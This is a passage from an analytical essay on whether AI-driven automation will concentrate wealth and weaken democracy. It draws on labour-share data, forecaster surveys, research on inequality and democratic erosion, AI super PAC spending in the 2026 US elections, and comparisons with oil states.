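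That is an average fall of about 0.4 points a year. The latest figure is 1.8 per cent, or about one point, lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*, so the decline has sped up. In the third quarter the share was again 1.6 per cent lower than a year before. On a broader measure, pay and benefits also fell, to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) forecasts that 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. This second measure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

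Neither measure deducts depreciation. When a company replaces worn-out or obsolete chips, the money it spends counts as capital income, although it makes no owner richer. AI hardware loses value quickly, so a data-centre boom can push the measured labour share down by more than owners gain.

Analysts disagree about AI's part in the decline. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes workers' low share of income at least partly to AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind it mostly predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He points to a decade of automation and to firms that hired too many people after the pandemic and then held back on hiring. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation as causes of the longer decline. The share fell for two decades before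 firms had useful language models, so AI can explain at most the recent acceleration, and a single year of faster decline is weak evidence that it explains even that.

### Jobs

Three studies from the second half of 2026 examined AI's effect on employment. In August, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. A Statistics Canada study, which the press covered in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

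The Canadian study also found that youth hiring fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy tends to hurt newcomers first, so AI is a convincing cause only to the extent that exposed jobs did worse than the rest, as they did in the American and French studies. The three results are compatible if AI has so far reduced openings for beginners in a limited set of jobs, by an amount that differs between countries.

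These results establish little about wealth. The American result concerns a group that owns very little, and it does not show whether the money saved on wages went to shareholders, to customers through lower prices, or to older colleagues. The French result suggests that firms hire fewer people before they dismiss anyone, which would delay any effect on total pay. The Canadian result is evidence against a large effect on hiring, but profits can rise while hiring holds steady. In the second quarter of 2026, US business output grew at an annual rate of 1.7 per cent while hours worked grew at 0.3 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour, the labour share of income falls even if no one is dismissed.

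The direct effect of lost entry-level jobs on wealth shares would be tiny. If US employers had cut a million jobs that paid $50,000 a year and kept all the wages as profit, their profits would have risen by $50 billion a year. Investors might value that at twenty times as much, or $1 trillion. The top 1 per cent would receive about half of this, which would raise their share of household wealth from 32.5 to 32.6 per cent. The larger effect would come later, if young people who could not find work never built up savings.

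### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical forecasts for the coming decades from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions. One coauthor, Trammell, has also argued, in work with Patel, that full automation would leave nearly everything to those who were richest at the start. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect anything AI systems have done since then.

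The survey described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this a 14 per cent chance on average, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which led the study. They gave a 47 per cent chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and robots manage basic chores. AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined 62 per cent chance, close to the economists' 61.

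If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75 per cent of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80 per cent in 2050, up from 71.2 per cent. The share was last at 80 per cent in 1939. The forecast's starting figure is higher than the Fed's 68.9 per cent, so the size of the rise is more reliable than the level. In the same scenario, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.5 per cent and a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, from 62.6 per cent to 55 per cent in 2050. The economists attribute about half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

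These changes are large by ordinary standards but far smaller than those Trammell and Patel describe. Part of the difference comes from expectations about how capable machines will affect the economy. A world in which robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people is close to full automation, yet most of the economists expect over half of adults to be in the labour force two decades later. Their 80 per cent range for participation in 2050 is 45.5 to 61 per cent, so even at the low end nearly half of adults would be working or looking for work. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

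In explaining their growth forecasts, economists cited shortages of energy and chips, tasks that still need people, and the decades it took for electrification to raise productivity. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are weaker for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to build power stations and reorganize their work around AI. Still, the survey's scenario doesn't guarantee that every bottleneck will be gone by then.

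Time also explains some of the gap. For the richest tenth's share to rise from 71.2 to 75 per cent in five years, their wealth has to grow about 4 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. To go from 75 to 80 per cent over the following twenty years, it needs to grow only about 1.4 per cent a year faster. At that later pace, their share would reach 95 per cent around 2160. The median forecasts therefore imply a fast rise followed by a slow one, which is roughly what a revaluation of shares would produce. Under full automation, the difference in growth rates should persist or widen, because other people would have almost no wages left to save. This pattern should be read with caution, though, because the medians for 2030 and 2050 may reflect different people's views.

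Trammell and Patel also predict what happens if governments do not tax capital heavily, whereas forecasters have to account for any taxes, crashes and wars they expect.

The richest tenth of US households numbers nearly 14 million, so its total share of wealth can hide large shifts within the group. Forecasters expect that share to be 80 per cent in 2050. Even if they are right, the top 0.1 per cent could triple their share from 15 to 45 per cent, while the share held by the rest of the tenth fell from 54 to 35 per cent. A forecast for the whole tenth therefore reveals little about the risk of a country run by three hundred families.

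## Whether concentrated wealth weakens democracy

The owners of AI each still have only one vote, however rich they become. To turn wealth into political power, they have to change how other people vote or what officials do, and they may fail. Political scientists have studied how often rich people succeed at this, but mostly where inequality was far lower than full automation might make it.

### How money can become political power

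The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* explains why one might expect inequality to weaken democracy, though it concludes that the link is doubtful. When the gap between rich and poor widens, most voters have more to gain from taxing the rich, so the rich have more reason to want weak legislatures. The rich also have more money to fund parties, buy news outlets and finance lawsuits, while their opponents have less.

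Election spending is the most visible way for the wealthy to seek political influence. Since two court rulings in 2010, groups called super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, provided they don't coordinate with the candidates. In the 2026 House and Senate races, outside groups spent $3.69 billion, more than the $3.33 billion the candidates themselves raised, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The 25 largest individual donors gave those groups at least $1.03 billion.

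Lobbying works best on laws that few voters follow. If a clause in a tax bill would save one company $100 million a year, and the cost were spread over 137 million US households, each household would lose about 73 cents a year. The company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while households have little reason to resist. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965. It applies more strongly when ownership is concentrated, because if a thousand firms shared the benefit, each could leave the lobbying to the others.

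Owners of news outlets can influence what voters read. In October 2024 the *Washington Post*, which Jeff Bezos owns, dropped an endorsement of Kamala Harris that its editorial staff had drafted. More than 200,000 subscribers cancelled within days, but Bezos could absorb that loss more easily than most publishers. Governments can also come to depend on a private service. Elon Musk has said he refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite network to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. A state that ran its tax office or its army on one company's AI models might give that company's owners a similar veto.

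Inequality can also damage democracy without any effort by the rich. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article for general readers by the political scientists Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, describes how. In unequal countries, supporters of rival parties tend to detest each other more, and they tolerate attacks on the courts rather than see the other side win. Some citizens also conclude that the system serves only the wealthy and isn't worth defending, an attitude Rau and Stokes call "institutional nihilism". Leaders who want fewer checks on their power exploit both attitudes. When Mexico's president Andrés Manuel López Obrador tried to discredit the country's electoral authority, he complained, among other things, that its officials earned too much.

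### Inequality and erosion in 92 countries

In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2025) tested whether unequal democracies are more likely to erode. To identify erosion, they followed a procedure by the political scientist Melis Laebens that uses expert ratings of, for example, purges of judges and harassment of journalists. A country counts as eroding if an elected leader's grab for power has clearly weakened two kinds of constraint on its government within five years: those from courts and the legislature, and those from voters, the press and civil society. Between 1995 and 2020, 22 countries went through 23 periods of erosion, which lasted nine years on average. These countries include Brazil, Hungary, India, Poland, Turkey and the United States.

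The data cover 1,922 country-years (Poland in 2016 is one). In the simplest version of the analysis, a logit model estimates the probability that a country is eroding in a given year from its Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, on the scale from 0 to 100:

x = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

| Gini | Case | x | Probability of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.4 | Sweden, 2017 | −3.17 | 4% |
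| 38.4 | United States, 2017 | −2.36 | 9% |
| 63 | About the highest on record | −0.71 | 33% |
| 75 | US if all income came from capital | 0.09 | 52% |

Rau and Stokes give the United States an 8.4 per cent probability of being in a period of erosion, slightly less than the formula gives with rounded coefficients. For South Africa, the most unequal democracy in their data, they give 31 per cent. If periods of erosion last nine years on average, 8.4 per cent corresponds to about a 1 per cent chance each year that one begins.

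The 52 per cent probability in the last row illustrates what the formula implies and is not a forecast. The Gini of 75 follows from Trammell and Patel's figures and lies far outside the data. The logit model assumes an S-shaped curve, and no democracy has ever been unequal enough to test that curve at 75. Starting from the US figure, the probability at 75 is roughly 25 per cent at one end of the slope's 95 per cent confidence interval and 79 per cent at the other. Governments might also tax some of the capital income and redistribute it, which would keep the Gini after taxes below 75.

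Rau and Stokes also replaced the Gini coefficient with the income and wealth shares of the top 1 per cent, the top tenth and the poorer half. Democratic erosion was more likely where the top groups had larger shares, and the wealth share of the top 1 per cent was the best predictor, though only by a small margin. A country's age as a democracy made no difference, although it used to protect against military coups. National income per person was a weaker and less consistent predictor than inequality.

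In a model that includes the calendar year, the odds of erosion rise by about 20 per cent each year. Over five years, that is slightly more than the increase associated with moving from Sweden's Gini to that of the United States. Rau and Stokes suspect that leaders copy one another. For example, Hugo Chávez rewrote Venezuela's constitution in 1999, and the presidents of Ecuador and Bolivia later did much the same. But other worldwide changes in those years, such as the spread of social media, could produce the same trend.

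### Whether inequality is the cause

The association could also arise if governments that erode democracy made their countries more unequal. Rau and Stokes think this is unlikely because incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, and even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi favoured more generous spending than competing right-wing parties did. This is a fair answer to the claim that erosion causes inequality, but weak institutions could still explain both. Weak courts and corrupt officials might let a few people grow rich for decades and then also fail to stop an ambitious president.

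Comparing each country only with itself at other times is one way to deal with such long-standing differences. Rau and Stokes also did this, and income inequality remained a significant predictor of erosion. However, countries where democracy never eroded contribute nothing to this kind of logit estimate, so it depends on the 22 where it did.

*Does inequality undermine democracy?* criticises Rau and Stokes's study as purely correlational. The post cites a 2015 paper that found very little evidence of an effect after addressing reverse causation, and a 2025 working paper that found no net effect. The blogger's own comparisons within countries over time gave mixed results, and any effects were tiny. The two sides disagree partly because the blogger used general scores of how democratic a country is, while Rau and Stokes looked for power grabs in countries that were already democracies. In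 the blogger's comparison across countries, the wealth share of the top 1 per cent had no significant relation to democracy, whereas Rau and Stokes found it the best predictor of all. Since AI would concentrate wealth before anything else, this conflict leaves a serious gap in the evidence.

The journal also printed a letter by K. Fiscella, who questioned models with so few variables. In *Reply to Fiscella*, Rau and Stokes (2025) answered that they had looked at corruption and found no robust association with erosion. They agreed that structural factors do not fully explain the recent wave, and called for more research on how inequality leads to erosion. Polarisation seems to explain only part of this link. A model that uses only polarisation and the calendar year ranks a country-year with erosion as more at risk than one without 83 per cent of the time, and adding the Gini coefficient raises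 this to 88 per cent.

It seems more likely than not that high inequality makes democracies somewhat easier to erode. That would still differ from the country of three hundred families, where the wealthy rule. The leaders in these data were politicians who won votes by appealing to resentment, often against the rich, and a president who has subdued the courts can seize a billionaire's company as easily as close a newspaper. The results support the premise that inequality weakens checks on rulers, but not the further idea that the wealthy become the rulers. Erosion also usually stopped short of dictatorship. Of the 22 countries, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by 2020 in the dataset Rau and Stokes used.

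### Whose wishes US policy follows

Other researchers have studied whether the affluent already get their way while democratic institutions are intact. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the views of people in the middle of the income distribution with those at the 90th percentile, and added the positions of major interest groups. A change happened about 45 per cent of the time when four in five affluent people favoured it, and about 18 per cent of the time when one in five did. Once they took the affluent and the interest groups into account, the views of the middle had almost no effect.

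Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent won 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that when two groups' views move together so closely, the statistical method Gilens and Page used can easily miss one group's influence.

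Gilens and Page answered that people have democracy only "by coincidence" if they get what they want just because richer people want it too. Their critics' count does show that the middle has some power, but a near-tie is a poor result for the middle, since far more people have incomes near or below the middle than near the 90th percentile. A more serious limitation is that people at the 90th percentile are well-paid professionals, not billionaires, and surveys rarely capture billionaires' views. The coincidence might also end. Professionals and average earners have similar views on many questions because both live mainly on wages, and both might agree less often with people who live on the profits of automated firms.

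### AI money in the 2026 elections

The congressional elections of 2026 were the first in which the AI industry spent heavily. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. That is about 2 per cent of all outside spending on congressional races. The $79 million excludes money spent through non-profit groups, which *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) calls "dark money".

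The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

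The largest sums went to a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written a state law on AI safety. The table gives the results in five races. The Colorado figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the rest come from Sataua.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (primary) | $8.1m against Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
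| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m for Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $0.59m for Flint | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th | $0.26m for Moskowitz | $0.86m for Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | – | $0.6m against Evans | Evans lost |

In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline", over the AI money. White puts the sum nearer $4.1 million. In New York, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not clearly advance Leading the Future's cause. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

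Richer donors did no better. Musk, whose SpaceX is partly an AI company, spent more than $200 million to help the Republican Ken Paxton win a Senate seat in Texas, and Paxton lost by 10 points. In "This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics" (Gioino, 2026), the election forecaster Logan Phillips says he has long treated outside spending as a poor predictor of results in his model, and that donations from ordinary individuals are a much better one. He puts Musk's spending over the whole cycle at about $450 million. For a person with a trillion dollars, this is 0.045 per cent of their wealth, equivalent to $90 for a household with $200,000. A donor that rich can afford to spend the same amount again every two years, even after losing.

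The losses are only weak evidence that the money didn't help. Donors spend most where a race is close or an ally is in trouble, so candidates with heavy outside support may lose often even if the money helps them. Republicans also had a bad year in 2026 and lost control of Congress. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how Paxton or Graham would have done without it.

The two AI networks also had aims beyond winning close races. Sledge found that just 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White explains such spending as a way to reward loyal legislators and build an impressive record of wins. The advertisements can serve these aims without mentioning AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes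 one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA, Trump's political movement, and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

AI donors copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which also provides the best test of whether the threat of spending deters legislators from opposing donors. In 2024 crypto groups spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where their opponent Sherrod Brown lost, and Fairshake, the main group, took credit. They spent $64 million to defeat Brown in 2026, and he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that much of the industry's leverage came from legislators' fear, which they now have less reason to feel. This is plausible, but a legislator in a close race might still prefer to avoid $64 million of hostile advertising. If fear leads legislators to drop a bill before a vote, election results will not reveal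 the effect.

### An unequal starting point

AI fortunes could supply much larger sums in future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei compares them with the fortune of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which was about 2 per cent of US output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes in the trillions. He worries that people this rich could steer government policy, and that the government's interest in the data-centre boom already ties it too closely to technology companies. Separately, he thinks democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people's work. Amodei stands to gain such a fortune himself, which makes his warning more credible in one respect, but he also leads a company that wants particular AI laws and gives money to promote them.

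Rockefeller's case is somewhat reassuring, because the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of his company, Standard Oil, in 1911, when his wealth was close to its height. The break-up restrained the company but made Rockefeller richer, because shares in the successor firms rose.

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) is less hopeful about today's institutions. He argues that AI would have done limited damage in the United States of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive and the government enforced antitrust law. Instead, it is arriving when American wealth is more concentrated than in Rockefeller's day. Krugman treats this concentration as both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital, so as wealth becomes more concentrated, further concentration becomes easier.

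If Krugman is right about this loop, the effect of a given increase in wealth depends on how unequal the country already is, and an average across 92 countries may understate the effect in the United States. The loop would also make it harder to separate cause from effect in data like those of Rau and Stokes. The comparison with the 1950s is less convincing as a point about democracy. Incomes were more equal then, but southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, so low inequality evidently does not guarantee strong democratic institutions.

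Krugman allows for one way out, a backlash against the very rich provoked by AI itself. There are signs of one. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress, and Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. But a gradual change in who owns the country's companies is much harder to notice than a data centre, which people can see and blame for their electricity bills. A wealth tax measure on California's ballot that night was trailing in the early count.

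## Whether citizens keep political power when their labour is not needed

The donors who lost elections in 2026 still needed many of the people who outvoted them. Employees ran the donors' companies, and taxes on wages helped pay for the courts and the police. Some writers on AI think democracy rests on this kind of dependence. In their view, rulers share power because people could otherwise stop working, stop paying taxes or refuse to fight, and rulers would lose that reason if machines did the work and the fighting.

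### Why elites gave up power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known version of this theory. They began by asking why a rich elite would ever let poor people vote if those voters would then tax the rich.

Suppose an elite has wealth of 100 and faces a 30 per cent chance of losing all of it in a revolt. If it does nothing, it keeps 70 on average. If redistributing 20 would prevent a revolt, the elite does so and keeps 80. If automated policing then cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 10 per cent, doing nothing leaves the elite with 90 on average. It now refuses to redistribute 20, and would give up at most 10 to prevent a revolt.

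This explains why an elite might hand over money, but not why it would hand over the vote. Money looks like the smaller concession, since the elite can stop paying once the unrest ends. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the poor know this and so may not accept the money. In their model, the poor can revolt only in some years, and the elite can break its promises in the others.

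Some invented figures show how this works. The elite can afford to pay each poor household $1,000 a year. Households value money a year from now at nine tenths of money today, money in two years at nine tenths of that, and so on. A revolt would be worth $5,000 to each household, after allowing for everything it would destroy. If q is the share of years in which a revolt is possible, the elite's promise is worth

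$1,000 + q × $9,000

because $1,000 in every later year would be worth $9,000 today. If revolt is possible one year in ten, the promise is worth $1,900, and the poor do better by revolting. If they get the vote instead, they can tax the elite every year, which is worth $10,000, and they stay at home. The vote makes the concession credible because it lets the poor set taxes in the safe years as well.

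In the model, the elite has less reason to share the vote when the poor can revolt more often. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, the promise would be worth $9,100, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote earlier. This also complicates the prediction about AI, because in a country without democracy, automated police that made revolts rarer, but no less likely to succeed, could give the elite more reason to offer the vote. The elite could safely offer nothing only if the police made revolt hopeless.

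British history gives the theory some support. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, although the First World War accounts for part of the increase. Grey's own reform fits the model less well because it left about 23 million people without a vote, and in the model the poor have no guaranteed gains from a reform that keeps them in the minority.

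Others doubt that fear of revolt was the main cause. Reviewing the literature in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) points out that countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory depends much more on how well the poor can organise than on how many of them own guns. But von Knebel also offers other explanations. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars, when governments needed conscripts and higher taxes. Industrial employers also increasingly needed educated workers.

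Historians dispute why rulers conceded the vote, and the answer affects when automation might threaten democracy. If rulers did so because they needed soldiers, the danger comes when armies automate, which could be long before or after offices do. If they did so because they needed skilled workers, democracy could weaken while armies still rely on human soldiers.

### The argument applied to AI

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to automation. In farming societies the elite's wealth was land, which a popular government could seize and divide. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad, so industrial elites had less to fear from voters. They also benefited from the schools that voters wanted. Meanwhile, refusing reform became more dangerous because workers lived close together in cities,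 armies depended on conscripts, and unrest in one place could disrupt production in many others.

Garfinkel expects automation to reverse these changes. Strikes would achieve nothing, governments would not need conscripts, and machines could put down protests. The rich would also have more to lose from elections. A large class of people living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for heavy taxes on capital, and money spent on them would no longer raise growth. In the example of the elite with wealth of 100, suppose that voters would now take 60 instead of 20. The elite would refuse to concede even if the chance of revolt were 50 per cent, because refusing would leave it with 50 on average and conceding would leave it with 40.

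Garfinkel would therefore bet against democracy over the next several centuries. Part of the case is that states have existed for about 5,000 years and democracy has been common for only 200. This is weak evidence for a forecast, because witch-hunting in Europe rose and vanished within about two centuries, but Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer. Nobody seems to have counted how often a 200-year-old trend reverses.

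The long history is also hard for the theory to explain, because for most of those 5,000 years farm labourers had no say in government, even though they grew nearly all the food and rulers could not have done without them. This suggests that being needed was not enough to give workers political power. Industrial workers could also withhold their work together, and AI could take that ability away well before full automation. If software could run a power grid for a month without staff, a strike would lose most of its force, even if the company preferred to employ staff in normal times.

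Rudolf Laine reached a similar conclusion in December 2024 by considering what states gain from their citizens. A modern state needs skilled workers and prosperous taxpayers to keep up with its rivals, so it has had selfish reasons to educate people and leave them fairly free. Those reasons would disappear if AI did the work. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* compared this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Drago and Laine published a series of essays under the same title in April 2025.

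Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a government has less reason to pay those teachers if the children will never earn a taxable wage. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. They expect governments of countries with advanced AI to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

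This account treats a state as an investor looking for a return. But politicians in a democracy also want to be re-elected, and an unemployed voter's ballot counts as much as an engineer's. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their argument is therefore strongest for dictatorships, and to apply it to a democracy they would have to explain how votes stop mattering.

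### The comparison with oil states

Oil-state governments already live on income that few of their citizens help to produce, so their history partly tests the argument. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, which reduces the pressure on it to answer to the public. It can also pay for larger security forces. Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually make countries more democratic.

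*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. If people generally behave like this, citizens who live on payments from AI companies might monitor their government less closely than citizens who pay taxes on their wages.

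*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) is the strongest challenge to the claim that oil makes countries more authoritarian. Oil producers differ from other countries in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, which might explain both their politics and their reliance on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic evidence that relying on oil made them more authoritarian.

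In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the others did so at more than twice the rate of countries with oil income of at least $100 a person, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500.

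Oil seems to have protected dictators only once the money went to their own governments. If private companies own the AI, a government will still have to collect taxes, but it will depend on a handful of companies for them. If rulers answer to whoever pays for the state, they will answer to those companies' owners. That outcome would be closer to the country of three hundred families than to Saudi Arabia. A government that owned the AI itself would be in the same position as the oil monarchs.

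Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the link between oil and autocracy since 1980 comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia were long-standing dictatorships with major oil industries, and both became democracies around the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner also find signs that oil helped new democracies survive in some regions. Ross is more confident that oil keeps autocrats in power, and cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. But he agrees that the evidence on existing democracies is mixed. Oil may stabilise rich democracies with strong institutions and undermine poorer ones with weak institutions.

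Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not damage. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its GDP, not far below Syria's 15 per cent. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and an active press. It put much of its oil money into a public fund, which was worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant by 2025. This is good evidence that a democracy can keep control of a windfall if it already has strong institutions. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

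Windfall revenue can help incumbents even where elections continue. Ross lists seven studies of regions within democratic or partly democratic countries, including Brazil, India and the United States. In all seven, sudden revenue from oil or similar sources helped local politicians stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in federal transfers was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found.

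Dictators with similar resource income have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much rulers feared for their survival, and find that threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict this for a ruler who can buy peace. The comparison with oil may still understate the risk from AI, because even the richest oil monarch has needed human soldiers and police, and a ruler with automated ones could treat people as Equatorial Guinea's did.

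### Keeping power without work

Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people useful. Trammell and Patel think this is hopeless in the long run because, if people remained essential to a growing economy, their wages would keep rising, and so would the profit from building a machine that could replace them. But Trammell and Patel do not conclude that democracy must fail.

They argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses. A very high tax on surgeons might lead to fewer operations. The same tax on someone who inherited a fleet of robot surgeons would not make the robots work less, though it might discourage the owner from buying more. People also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so taxing it heavily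 might not set a precedent for other interference with people's rights.

Garfinkel draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, because a tax that is easy to impose gives the rich more reason to fear elections. Both could be right, since easier redistribution would help voters who control the government but would also give owners a stronger motive to take that control from them. The owners' success would depend largely on whom the police and army obeyed. Trammell and Patel themselves note that revolutions may be much easier to suppress when a ruling elite has a robotic army.

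Trammell and Patel also question whether people have power only because production needs them. The ability to destroy things can also give people power, and AI may spread that ability, for instance by making biological weapons easier to engineer. They compare the problem to physical fitness. When jobs stopped being physical, many people became fat, and the solution was to go to the gym, not to return to manual labour. Similarly, a society might deliberately create a substitute for the power that workers once had as a by-product of their jobs. Trammell and Patel want the substitute to give people enough power to "demand a say" in laws but not enough to bring down the world. They do not describe what it would be.

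Biological weapons would be a poor substitute for strikes. A virus can't be called off after its release, as a strike can when the employer gives in. A strike also needs the support of many people, whereas a single person might release a virus, so the threat would give power to the most ruthless citizens rather than the majority. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay added that such weapons mostly endanger people, so they would threaten a state less as it came to run on machines. The state would also have good reason to restrict any population that could make them.

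Peaceful disruption, such as blocking the roads to a data centre, is closer to a strike. It works only while the authorities cannot easily prevent it or are unwilling to use force. According to Boix in *AI and democracy*, AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people.

A different reply is that rights can outlast the bargain that created them. Pensioners do not work, cannot strike and are unlikely to revolt, yet they vote and governments pay them. The same is true of many people with severe disabilities. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that fear of revolution was probably not the only cause of democratisation, and that other causes, including changes in elites' values, probably contributed, especially to votes for women. If people gained some rights without posing a threat, they might also be able to keep them that way.

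Pensioners, however, have the support of workers, whom governments need. Many workers have retired parents, and most expect to draw a pension one day, so a government that abandoned the old would anger the young as well. If nobody worked, no group would have that leverage to use on another's behalf. The comparison therefore shows that a minority can keep its rights without working, but not that everyone could.

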